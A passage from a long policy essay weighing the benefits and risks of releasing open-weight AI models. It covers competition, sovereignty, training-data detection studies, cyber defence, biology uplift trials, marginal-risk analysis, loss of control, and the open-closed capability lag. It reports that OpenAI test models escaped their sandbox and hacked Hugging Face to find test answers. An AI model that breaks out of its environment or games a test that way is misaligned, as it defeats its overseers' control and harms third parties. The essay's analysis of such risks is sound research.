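Free weights still cost money to run, and most organizations will pay a hosting company to run the largest models. Open release helps these organizations too, because any company with the hardware can offer the same model and compete on price. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it.

The signers expect this rivalry to spread to chips, cloud services and applications. Developers already compete in this way. Amazon and Prime Intellect, for example, used Z.ai's base model to build rivals to Z.ai's assistant.

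The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique, which matters to open groups because much of their training data comes from other companies' models. The signers want targeted legal and commercial rules against unlawful copying of closed models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports such rules in the company's statement on open-weight models, but he also wants a crackdown on what he calls industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies.

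One objection is that free models can drive out the developers who would have made the next ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because investors see less profit in a product whose weights are free. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, argues that Chinese open models are already displacing American open developers. Brooks, who favours open release, accepts that if progress depends on ever larger training runs, only a few rich firms will be able to make the best models, and they may share them only for a time. Users of open models get lower prices now, but the supply depends on companies that have a reason other than selling the models to give away expensive work.

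### Control over data and the model

Organizations that adopt AI don't want to depend on one supplier or lose what they have built when the supplier changes its terms. The signers say open weights solve this, since a customer can keep its data, adapt the model and run it wherever it likes. Brooks adds that a customer who runs the model on its own machines never sends its prompts to the provider, while a closed provider can only promise not to misuse them.

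The weights alone are enough for all of this, but the customer also takes over the provider's work of filtering requests, watching for attacks and replacing faulty versions. The executives in the Wall Street Journal article were still struggling to make open models secure. According to CNAS, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and found significant security vulnerabilities. Brooks argues that auditors can probe an open model for hidden faults before anyone relies on it. Auditors can run more kinds of test on an open model than a closed interface allows, but tests rarely find faults that nobody thought to look for.

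### National independence

Few countries can afford to train a competitive model from scratch, so many adapt an existing one. CNAS's Sovereign AI Index (2026) tracks government-backed projects and finds that most with a known base model started from open weights released by a foreign developer. Three in five of those starting models came from the United States. Llama was the most common in mid-2026, with Mistral and Google's Gemma tied for second. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists Danish, Bulgarian and Polish projects among the six built wholly or partly on Mistral's models.

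Ukraine chose Gemma on the grounds that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box", according to a Ukrainian statement in a Tony Blair Institute report. That is a modest idea of independence, and probably a realistic one. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests the term "AI agency" instead, meaning a country's ability to make choices that suit its interests. On this view, a modified open model is a fallback in case a foreign supplier cuts off access. It is a good fallback, because no foreign company or government can switch off a copy already running in Kyiv.

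But a country that holds today's weights has no right to the next version. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* warns that many national projects will have to find another model to build on if Meta keeps its future leading models closed. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October 2026, covers the same possibility.

The obvious alternative is a Chinese model, which creates its own dependency. The European think tank CFG raises this objection to relying on open source for European sovereignty, and adds that Mistral does not compete at the frontier. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models with Huawei's expansion in telecoms. The supplier gives away the weights, sells the products around them and ends up controlling the customer's choices. The comparison is imperfect, since moving a downloaded model to another host is much easier than replacing a phone network.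 But a country that also buys the supplier's cloud services and tools will find it harder to switch.

### Concentrated power and dissidents

The letter's signers warn that relying on a few closed models gives their providers control of critical technology and creates single points of failure. Brooks calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent the tools they need from a handful of companies. A closed provider can raise its price, change the model or refuse a customer. If a comparable open model exists, the customer can switch to it, and the provider has to take that into account.

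However, open weights don't give people the chips and data centres needed to train and run large models, and the companies that have them keep much of their power. Alex Gladstein mentions in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (November 2026) that Nvidia, the world's leading supplier of AI chips, has bought Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models. Open weights also do little to limit states. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will use its own powerful models to gain lasting military superiority or to repress its people, and he considers it irrelevant whether those models are open.

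Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, focuses on people who live under such governments. He imagines a dissident using AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her queries, a government can demand them, and a spy or dishonest employee can steal them. If she runs a model on her own laptop, her queries stay there. Closed services also usually require a credit card from an accepted bank, which excludes billions of people, while anyone with an internet connection can download open weights.

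He reports that the foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of rights advocates in the past year. Activists have used AI to build online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for organizing protests more securely. These cases show that AI is useful to activists, but he doesn't say that the projects ran on local models. He also admits that local AI is at an early stage, because models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. For now, someone who can't afford a powerful computer must trust whoever hosts the model.

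The essay has two other weaknesses. Gladstein asks why the top American AI companies oppose open weights, and puts the number of signers at more than 150. By early August there were over 270, including OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic had stated that it has never advocated a ban. He also says little about what the available open models are like. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, and the US government tests that CNAS describes found them deeply aligned with the Communist Party's ideology. An activist with the skill can fine-tune some of that away. Police and security services can download the same weights, although many already have access to capable models.

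### What scientists can study with weights, data and code

With only a model's weights, scientists can examine its internal signals, retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. But they can't look up what data it was trained on, and several studies from 2026 show how hard it is to work this out from the weights.

The studies test membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. An author might want to know this for a copyright claim, a patient out of concern for privacy, and a researcher to check whether the training data included the test questions. Many earlier tests of these methods compared old texts that were probably in the training data with newer ones that could not have been. Simple programs could often tell the two groups apart by their wording,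 without using the model.

A fair test of methods for detecting training data needs two groups of similar texts and certainty about which group the model trained on. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-DETECT*, used OLMo 2 because, by their account, only it and Olmo 3 give complete access to the data from pretraining, mid-training (a shorter stage on selected data) and post-training. They matched texts from the published data with others of the same kind, and searched the entire training set to make sure it didn't contain close copies of those others. They then tried 18 detection methods, measuring the chance that each gave a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best methods reached 0.68.

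The results can be even worse for post-training data. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) ran the whole post-training sequence on the Olmo 3 base model themselves, using 2.15 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 reinforcement learning prompts. At each stage they held back 250 examples for each of four kinds of task. The best of 13 methods averaged 0.558. It reached about 0.66 for SFT examples, but was close to guessing for preference pairs (0.52) and reinforcement learning prompts (0.50).

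Zhang and colleagues controlled the post-training examples, so they could have run this sequence on an open-weight base model whose training data was secret. But they could not have checked whether that model had already seen the examples they held back.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, needed still more released material. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of the smallest OLMo 2 model, replacing some of its documents with new ones. The new documents came from 7,814 pairs of similar documents, with one from each pair chosen by coin flip. They compared the result with the Allen Institute's own run, which had used the same data in the same order apart from the replaced documents. They could do this only because the institute had published the data, the random seed that fixed its order, and the version of the model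 saved just before this stage.

Even with that nearly perfect comparison, the main method caught only 3.8 percent of newly inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Groups of documents are easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80 percent chance of showing that the model had trained on the collection. A publisher with many articles might therefore be able to prove that a model trained on them, even if someone with a single article could not. The test needs 87 pairs if the only comparison is the earlier saved version. The model has only 1 billion weights, and larger ones may memorize more.

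These methods work poorly, so outsiders can't reliably use the weights of DeepSeek V4 to audit its secret training data. The only dependable record is still what the developer publishes. The letter's signers call for public investment in shared datasets, but they don't ask developers to publish the data behind their models, which limits the transparency the letter promises.

These studies support releasing fully open models of modest size more than releasing the most capable ones, because all three used models with 32 billion weights or fewer. But some behaviour may appear only in stronger models, which scientists would then need to study directly. Publishing the data can also expose private conversations, which WildChat contained.

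### Whether openness helps defenders

The signers reason that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. Open weights give many more security teams access to such models. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched a group of companies with the same message. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* urges regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The signers also argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, because they can be breached or misused, and can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

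On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The security team first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with closed models from commercial providers, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

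Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with their refusals reduced and without the filters it uses on public products. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

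This is good evidence that closed models can fail seriously, but it doesn't show that releasing those models would have been safer. Nobody had published or stolen the weights, and the victim learned the source of the attack only from OpenAI. OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for an internal test, and anyone can do the same to a model they have downloaded. Afterwards, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it, which a developer can't do once copies are in circulation.

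The investigation is more direct evidence for open models, since an open model did a job that the closed models had refused. But a closed developer can also make exceptions for defenders. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which offers its models' hacking-related abilities to approved security teams. This can give defenders a better model than attackers have, whereas an open release gives both sides the same one. The drawbacks are that a team needs approval before an emergency starts and must be willing to send its logs to the provider.

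Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, but says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Few companies could follow this advice today. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* points out that most companies' security teams lack Hugging Face's processors and skill, and that attackers can use the same open models without refusals.

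### The analogy with open-source software

The signers compare open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They say open-source software proved that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) also starts from the importance of open-source software to the modern economy.

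The traditional case for open source software partly applies to open models. Independent teams can test an open model in ways that its developer never tried, and share the tools they build. Defenders can also use the model to find and fix security holes in their own programs. The traditional case applies almost unchanged to this second use, because what they are repairing is software.

The analogy with open-source software applies less well to the model itself. A programmer can read source code and work out what each line does, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. In this respect, publishing weights is more like publishing a finished program without its source code. The training data and code are closer to the source, so Olmo 3, which was released with both, fits the analogy much better than DeepSeek V4.

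Repairs also work differently. When someone finds a security flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a corrected version, and users install it to protect themselves. If an open model turns out to help with serious crimes, the developer can publish a corrected version too, but a criminal has no reason to install it. CFG says thousands of variants without safety training already circulate, and cautions against simply applying policy arguments from open-source software to advanced models.

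Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. This is plausible for an organization that runs a model carefully for its own purposes. The dispute is mainly about the risk that someone might use the model to attack other people.

### Biology and the speed of defence

In the Anthropic statement, Amodei accepts much of the letter, including its claims about access and customers' control. He disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation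 Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

Defenders did a little better in that example than he suggests, since regulators authorized the first vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. But by then the virus had spread around the world, and producing and delivering enough doses took much longer. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but vaccines need trials, factories and clinics, and giving every researcher a better model would speed up only some of that work. The letter's argument about defenders covers only cybersecurity, and the same reasoning is much weaker in biology.

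Amodei is least certain about the attack, saying only that capable models may make one this easy. How much an open release would add to the danger depends on what attackers can already use. Brooks noted in 2025 that experts were still unsure how much AI helps people develop or use pandemic pathogens. He also pointed to barriers outside the model, such as controls by companies that supply synthetic biology services. Models have improved greatly since then, so that earlier uncertainty is little reassurance.

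Amodei wants tests before release to decide whether each capable model, open or closed, should be released. The signers also support rigorous testing, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for a demonstrated harm is easier to justify when engineers can repair the damage afterwards than when the harm is an epidemic.

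## The case against: misuse of models that cannot be recalled

The main argument against releasing a capable model's weights rests on three premises:

1. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw them, watch how people use them or reliably keep the model safe.
2. Some models can help a person cause grave harm, such as an epidemic, or soon will.
3. Some people want to cause such harm.

If all three are true, releasing such a model gives dangerous people help that the developer can never take back. Whether the developer should keep it closed depends on how much of that help these people could get elsewhere and how much good the release would do for everyone else.

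Few people dispute that a release is permanent. The companies that signed the July letter concede it, although Brookings plays down the contrast with closed models. Removing a model's refusals takes little expertise or money, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

The claim about grave harm is more controversial. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the hard limits on biological, chemical and nuclear attacks are hands-on expertise, laboratory access, materials, equipment and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, rather than text from a model. It adds that closed models can supply much of the same text, and that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does. Those last two points show only that one more American release would add little to the risk, not that the text is harmless.

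Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, that few of the people who want to kill on a large scale are good at it. In Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents by non-state actors, the median number of deaths is zero. He still doubts that open release can continue in the long run, but he disagrees that anyone has to act before the first harm.

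### Why it matters that a release is permanent

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to withdraw access among the properties that distinguish open models. A developer can ask download sites to remove a model, but people keep the copies they already have. Restricting who may download a model is also hard to enforce. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked it in March 2023.

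When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, its developer has a reason to wait, because they can still release it next year but can't undo a release. The downside is that users go without the model in the meantime. The reason to wait also weakens once another developer has released a comparable model.

The danger of a released model can also change while its weights stay the same. In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) expects that by 2035 anyone will be able to jailbreak today's best models, and that some of their abilities, especially in biology, will be as deadly as they are now. This seems right for biology but less so for hacking. By 2035, companies will have repaired or replaced much of the software that a 2026 model can attack, but people will be about as vulnerable to a new virus as they are today, unless vaccines and detection improve greatly.

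### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues argue that claims about misuse should be judged by marginal risk, which they define as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology, such as web search. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if Wikipedia explains it equally well.

They adapted their test from a method in computer security. The table applies its six steps to an amateur who wants to make a known virus with help from an open chat model.

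| Step | What the analyst has to establish | An amateur and a known virus |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would attack, how, and with what resources | One person with little laboratory experience and no state support |
| 2. Existing risk | How serious the threat is without open models | Much of the science is public, but attacks are rare and usually fail |
| 3. Existing defences | What already stops such attacks | Controls on materials, screening of DNA orders, and the need for skill and a laboratory |
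| 4. Marginal risk | What the open model adds to web search or a closed model | Studies that compare people with and without AI |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether society can counter the added risk | Better screening is feasible, but vaccines are slow to develop and deliver |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions could change the result | Newer models, more skilled users, and how well harmless tests stand in for real attacks |

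An analysis of a state weapons programme would differ, starting with the first row, because a state already has experts and laboratories. An analysis of email fraud would also differ, because attacks are common but providers already scan messages and network traffic for them.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk in two other cases. They judged it low for the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use AI too, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, where they saw no easy defence. Image generators cause that problem more than chat models do.

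The paper also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. According to the paper's website (Stanford CRFM, 2024), an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models add risk.

The choice of comparison in the fourth step matters. Most biology studies compare people who have a model only with people who have just web search, which measures what AI adds. Measuring what openness adds requires comparing an open model with a closed one, and the result depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work.

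### What the biology studies have found

In October 2023, researchers at MIT examined what open language models could tell someone who wanted to make a virus capable of causing a pandemic. They concluded that preventing AI-assisted mass harm required keeping model weights from spreading. But they had no comparison group that used only the internet, so they could not tell how much the models added.

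RAND, a policy research organization, and OpenAI then ran studies comparing people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. According to a 2024 Stanford HAI post about the marginal-risk paper, neither organization found that people with a language model did significantly better. OpenAI's participants scored slightly higher with GPT-4, but the difference could have been due to chance.

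Models improved quickly after that. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In Anthropic's trials that year, novices with AI made notably better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than those without it. The trials were small, but they contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

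*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Novices with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with AI also beat experts who worked without it. Only 57 novices took part, but they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so a more skilled user could probably have got better results from them.

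Laboratory work also takes practical skill, and the evidence there is weaker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make *E. coli* bacteria produce a particular protein fragment. The pilot had only about ten participants, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

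The main laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus common in gene therapy, and had to find methods and choose materials without help from staff.

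| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew human cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The study therefore found no benefit on its main measure. But few people finished, and the number who did differed by only one between the two groups. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

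More detailed measures favour AI. When Hong and colleagues combined results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle cells better than text can.

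*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) draws on the participants' notebooks and chats to identify a cause of failure other than poor hands-on skill. Many readers had taken the result as proof that such skill is the main barrier. One task began with choosing DNA fragments from a list, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used them. Only 29 started the laboratory work with the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent implied by the original count.

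The AI models had given much of the wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They tested the models' advice without running a new laboratory trial, so we still don't know how much today's models would help a novice in a laboratory. These trials also leave out much of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and the laboratory trials tested only novices. A trained biologist might gain more from AI because they can recognize a bad answer.

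The evidence has changed considerably since 2024. AI models now clearly help novices with the parts of biology done at a computer, and may help a little in the laboratory. That is still well below the fivefold gain that most worried the forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial found a gain that large.

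These findings come from closed models, but similar abilities are already publicly available. A version of gpt-oss that OpenAI deliberately made dangerous came close in biology to o3, which was among the models in both large studies. Hong and colleagues also used models without the separate safety filters that developers of closed models normally apply, and anyone can run an open model without such filters.

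How much risk openness adds is less clear. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information from AI models despite their safeguards, so an attacker in 2025 gained little by choosing an open model over a closed one. Safeguards on closed models have since become stricter, and Alexander complains about how readily Claude Fable refuses biology questions. If those safeguards work, an equally capable open model adds more risk now than it would have in 2025.

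### When every step is small

Each open release becomes part of what already exists, so the next model faces an easier comparison. Suppose every release raises the yearly risk of a serious attack by 15 percent over the release before it. If the risk was $R_0$ at the start, then after $n$ releases it is

$$R_n = R_0 \times 1.15^{\,n}$$

If ten developers in turn each release a model that raises the risk of misuse by 15 percent, the risk roughly quadruples. OpenAI's researchers warned of a similar effect when they tested gpt-oss.

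A developer deciding whether to release one model can still reasonably compare it with the last release. If people already have the ninth model, withholding the tenth prevents only the last 15 percent. But the developers together cause the whole increase, and a government that sets rules for all of them could prevent most of it. A government should therefore measure risk from a fixed point, such as what an attacker could do with only web search, and decide how much total risk it will accept.

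Stanford CRFM explains that analysts can measure marginal risk against different baselines, including hypothetical ones. Stanford HAI also warns that low marginal risk today doesn't rule out higher marginal risk later.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm will follow, because others may later fine-tune the model in ways that weaken its safety training. It therefore calls for new evaluations when specified changes occur. These could alert the public and inform decisions about the next model, but the developer still could not withdraw the old one.

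### Loss of control

Harm could also come without anyone choosing to misuse a model. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues aims that nobody gave it, and people can no longer stop it. Open release could make this more likely. Even if a developer managed to align a model, meaning that it reliably acted as people intended, anyone with the weights could train it to behave differently. And a developer can shut down a closed model that misbehaves, but copies of an open one may run on machines the developer doesn't know about.

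People worried about AI disagree about how much this matters. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an early 2026 reply to an essay by Dario Amodei, takes one of the more alarmed positions. It objects that Amodei relies heavily on training that shapes a model's behaviour, which offers little or no protection once others can retrain the model.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) took a more moderate position in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. *To open-source or to not open-source*, a review of their report, quotes their view that sharing models "remains a valuable practice in most cases". But they expected some highly capable models to be too risky to release at first, though these might become safe later as society's defences improved. They recommended that developers test how others could modify a model and consider alternatives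 to open release, such as staged release or access for selected researchers. They also wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

The review questions whether openness causes many of the risks in the report, since they also arise when a company builds and deploys a capable closed model. This objection is stronger for loss of control than for biological misuse. A company with a closed model can refuse to help someone make a virus, but the model may still act in ways the company didn't intend.

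In the Anthropic statement of July 2026, Amodei ranks misuse and alignment problems second to his fear of authoritarian governments, and agrees that open models may carry more of these risks than closed ones. But he argues that banning American businesses from using open models would not reduce the risks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would rather keep advanced chips out of China and require safety tests before release. He says the tests would have to be global and include China to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons out of self-interest. His plan therefore depends on an agreement that may never be reached, whereas a single developer can withhold a model now without one.

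Alexander is neutral on open release for now. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If closed developers learn to align their models, which he says nobody has yet done, they will have that time to prepare for dangerous open models, and will have stronger models to defend against them afterwards.

Alexander also thinks the risk is smaller than it looked in 2016, when he objected to OpenAI's original plan to publish its work. He feared then that anyone with the model could become a frontier laboratory. Improving a leading model has since turned out to need so much computing power that most people who download one can only use it. Prime Intellect is a partial exception, because it turned a downloaded base model into a capable assistant, but it had 512 high-end processors.

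*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a LessWrong post by danielms (2026), builds on the same point. It argues that the urgent danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more powerful AI systems. Current open models are not intelligent enough to do this and cannot work for long enough, and groups outside the leading companies lack the computing power. The post therefore calls for stopping frontier development and argues that this does not require banning open models.

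danielms works for a company that serves open models and discloses this. The argument is still reasonable as a claim about priorities, and the journalist Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, also focuses on closed developers, which intend to hand more and more of their AI research to AI. But it doesn't show that open models are safe from misuse. And if governments did stop development at the leading companies, open models could catch up with them unless the same rules applied to their makers.

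Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes slowing AI down with a law that would require companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. The law might reduce funding for frontier development, because rivals could immediately sell the same model. But it would not cover internal models, where danielms and Piper see the greatest danger, and it would make every dangerous ability of a public model permanently available.

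### Waiting for the first harm

Alexander's case for waiting is mainly political. He observes that the public resists even the smallest sacrifice to prepare for a disaster but accepts, or even demands, drastic measures after one. Supporters of open models are numerous and committed, so he thinks a campaign for an early ban would use up the influence of people worried about AI and probably still fail. He concludes that they should fight for measures in advance only where it would be too late to react after the first harm.

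He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He thinks hacking doesn't, because criminals would cause billions of dollars in damage and governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He expects bioterrorism to follow a similar course, since AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. In his view, an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people would be enough to make governments "ban everything".

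The argument depends on small harms arriving before large ones. Alexander himself raises the strongest objection, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt one during the interval. If the effect of AI on such attacks doubles every four months, it takes three years to grow from twofold to a thousandfold. If AI-assisted attempts occur at random, once every two years on average, the chance of no attempt in those three years is $e^{-1.5}$, or 22 percent. With one attempt every five years, it is 55 percent. These rates are invented, but they show that small harms may well not come first as a warning.

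Alexander replies that better AI will probably bring more attempts, and that hacking alone will get people's attention. More attempts would make a warning more likely. But a hacking scare might not help prevent biological misuse, because governments could respond by fixing software without restricting model releases.

The laboratory trial gives another reason for doubt, because participants with AI got further at nearly every step but were no more likely to finish than those without it. Would-be attackers could improve in the same way for years without harming anyone, then begin to succeed once models help with the last difficult step. With a contagious virus, the first success might be a large disaster, because the virus can spread without an attacker delivering it to each victim.

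Governments would also have to recognize the warning. If an attacker runs a model at home, no company has a record of the conversations, so investigators might never learn that AI was involved.

Two of Alexander's examples of the public's reaction, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and Covid-19, were enormous disasters. They show that people react strongly to large harms, but offer little evidence of how people react to small ones. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 support his case better, since they killed five people but led to a large increase in spending on biological defence.

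Some harm from open models has already happened without causing a general ban. Stephen Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that offenders prefer open models for making sexual images of children, because they can run them offline with little chance of detection. These are mainly image models, and the harm is severe and widespread, though less visible than a terrorist attack. A series of serious software flaws came to light in October 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) discusses them as a possible sign that the hacking risk was becoming real, and says the response so far has mostly been a rush to repair software.

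Even a swift ban would leave every model released before it in circulation. How much it protected people would depend on how dangerous those models already were. The first attack might not show this, because an amateur might kill two people with a model that could help a trained biologist kill many more.

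## How far open models trail closed ones, and the test case of hacking

When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its developer's safeguards limit misuse until an open model catches up, usually some months later. Defenders can use that time to prepare.

Even a lead of a few months helps against hacking, because software can be repaired quickly. Anthropic tried to use that lead in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete attacks on software by itself. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) in critical software.

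The lag is also easier to measure for hacking than for biology. Testers can let a model attack an isolated network and have a program check how far it got.

### The British estimate: four to seven months

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two open models for its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*: DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April, and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. For each, the researchers looked for closed models that had done about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

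The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest need some technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight usually need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

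The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models of its time. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore probably longer than the headline range of four to seven months.

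UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few tests of this kind. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. Its earlier internal tests, on open models released between January and September 2025, found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

Open models are also cheaper to use, an advantage that a lag in months doesn't measure. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although each attempt would probably get less far.

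The researchers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly. But the simulated network had no defenders, security tools or penalty for setting off alarms. The researchers also warn that the study doesn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump made in April by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the largest they had seen.

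### The American tests and Kimi K3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the same weeks and reached the same estimate for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal at hacking to Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In overall ability, which also covers mathematics, science and software, the closest match was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is six months older than GLM-5.2.

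The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, with partial credit for each stage. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
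| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

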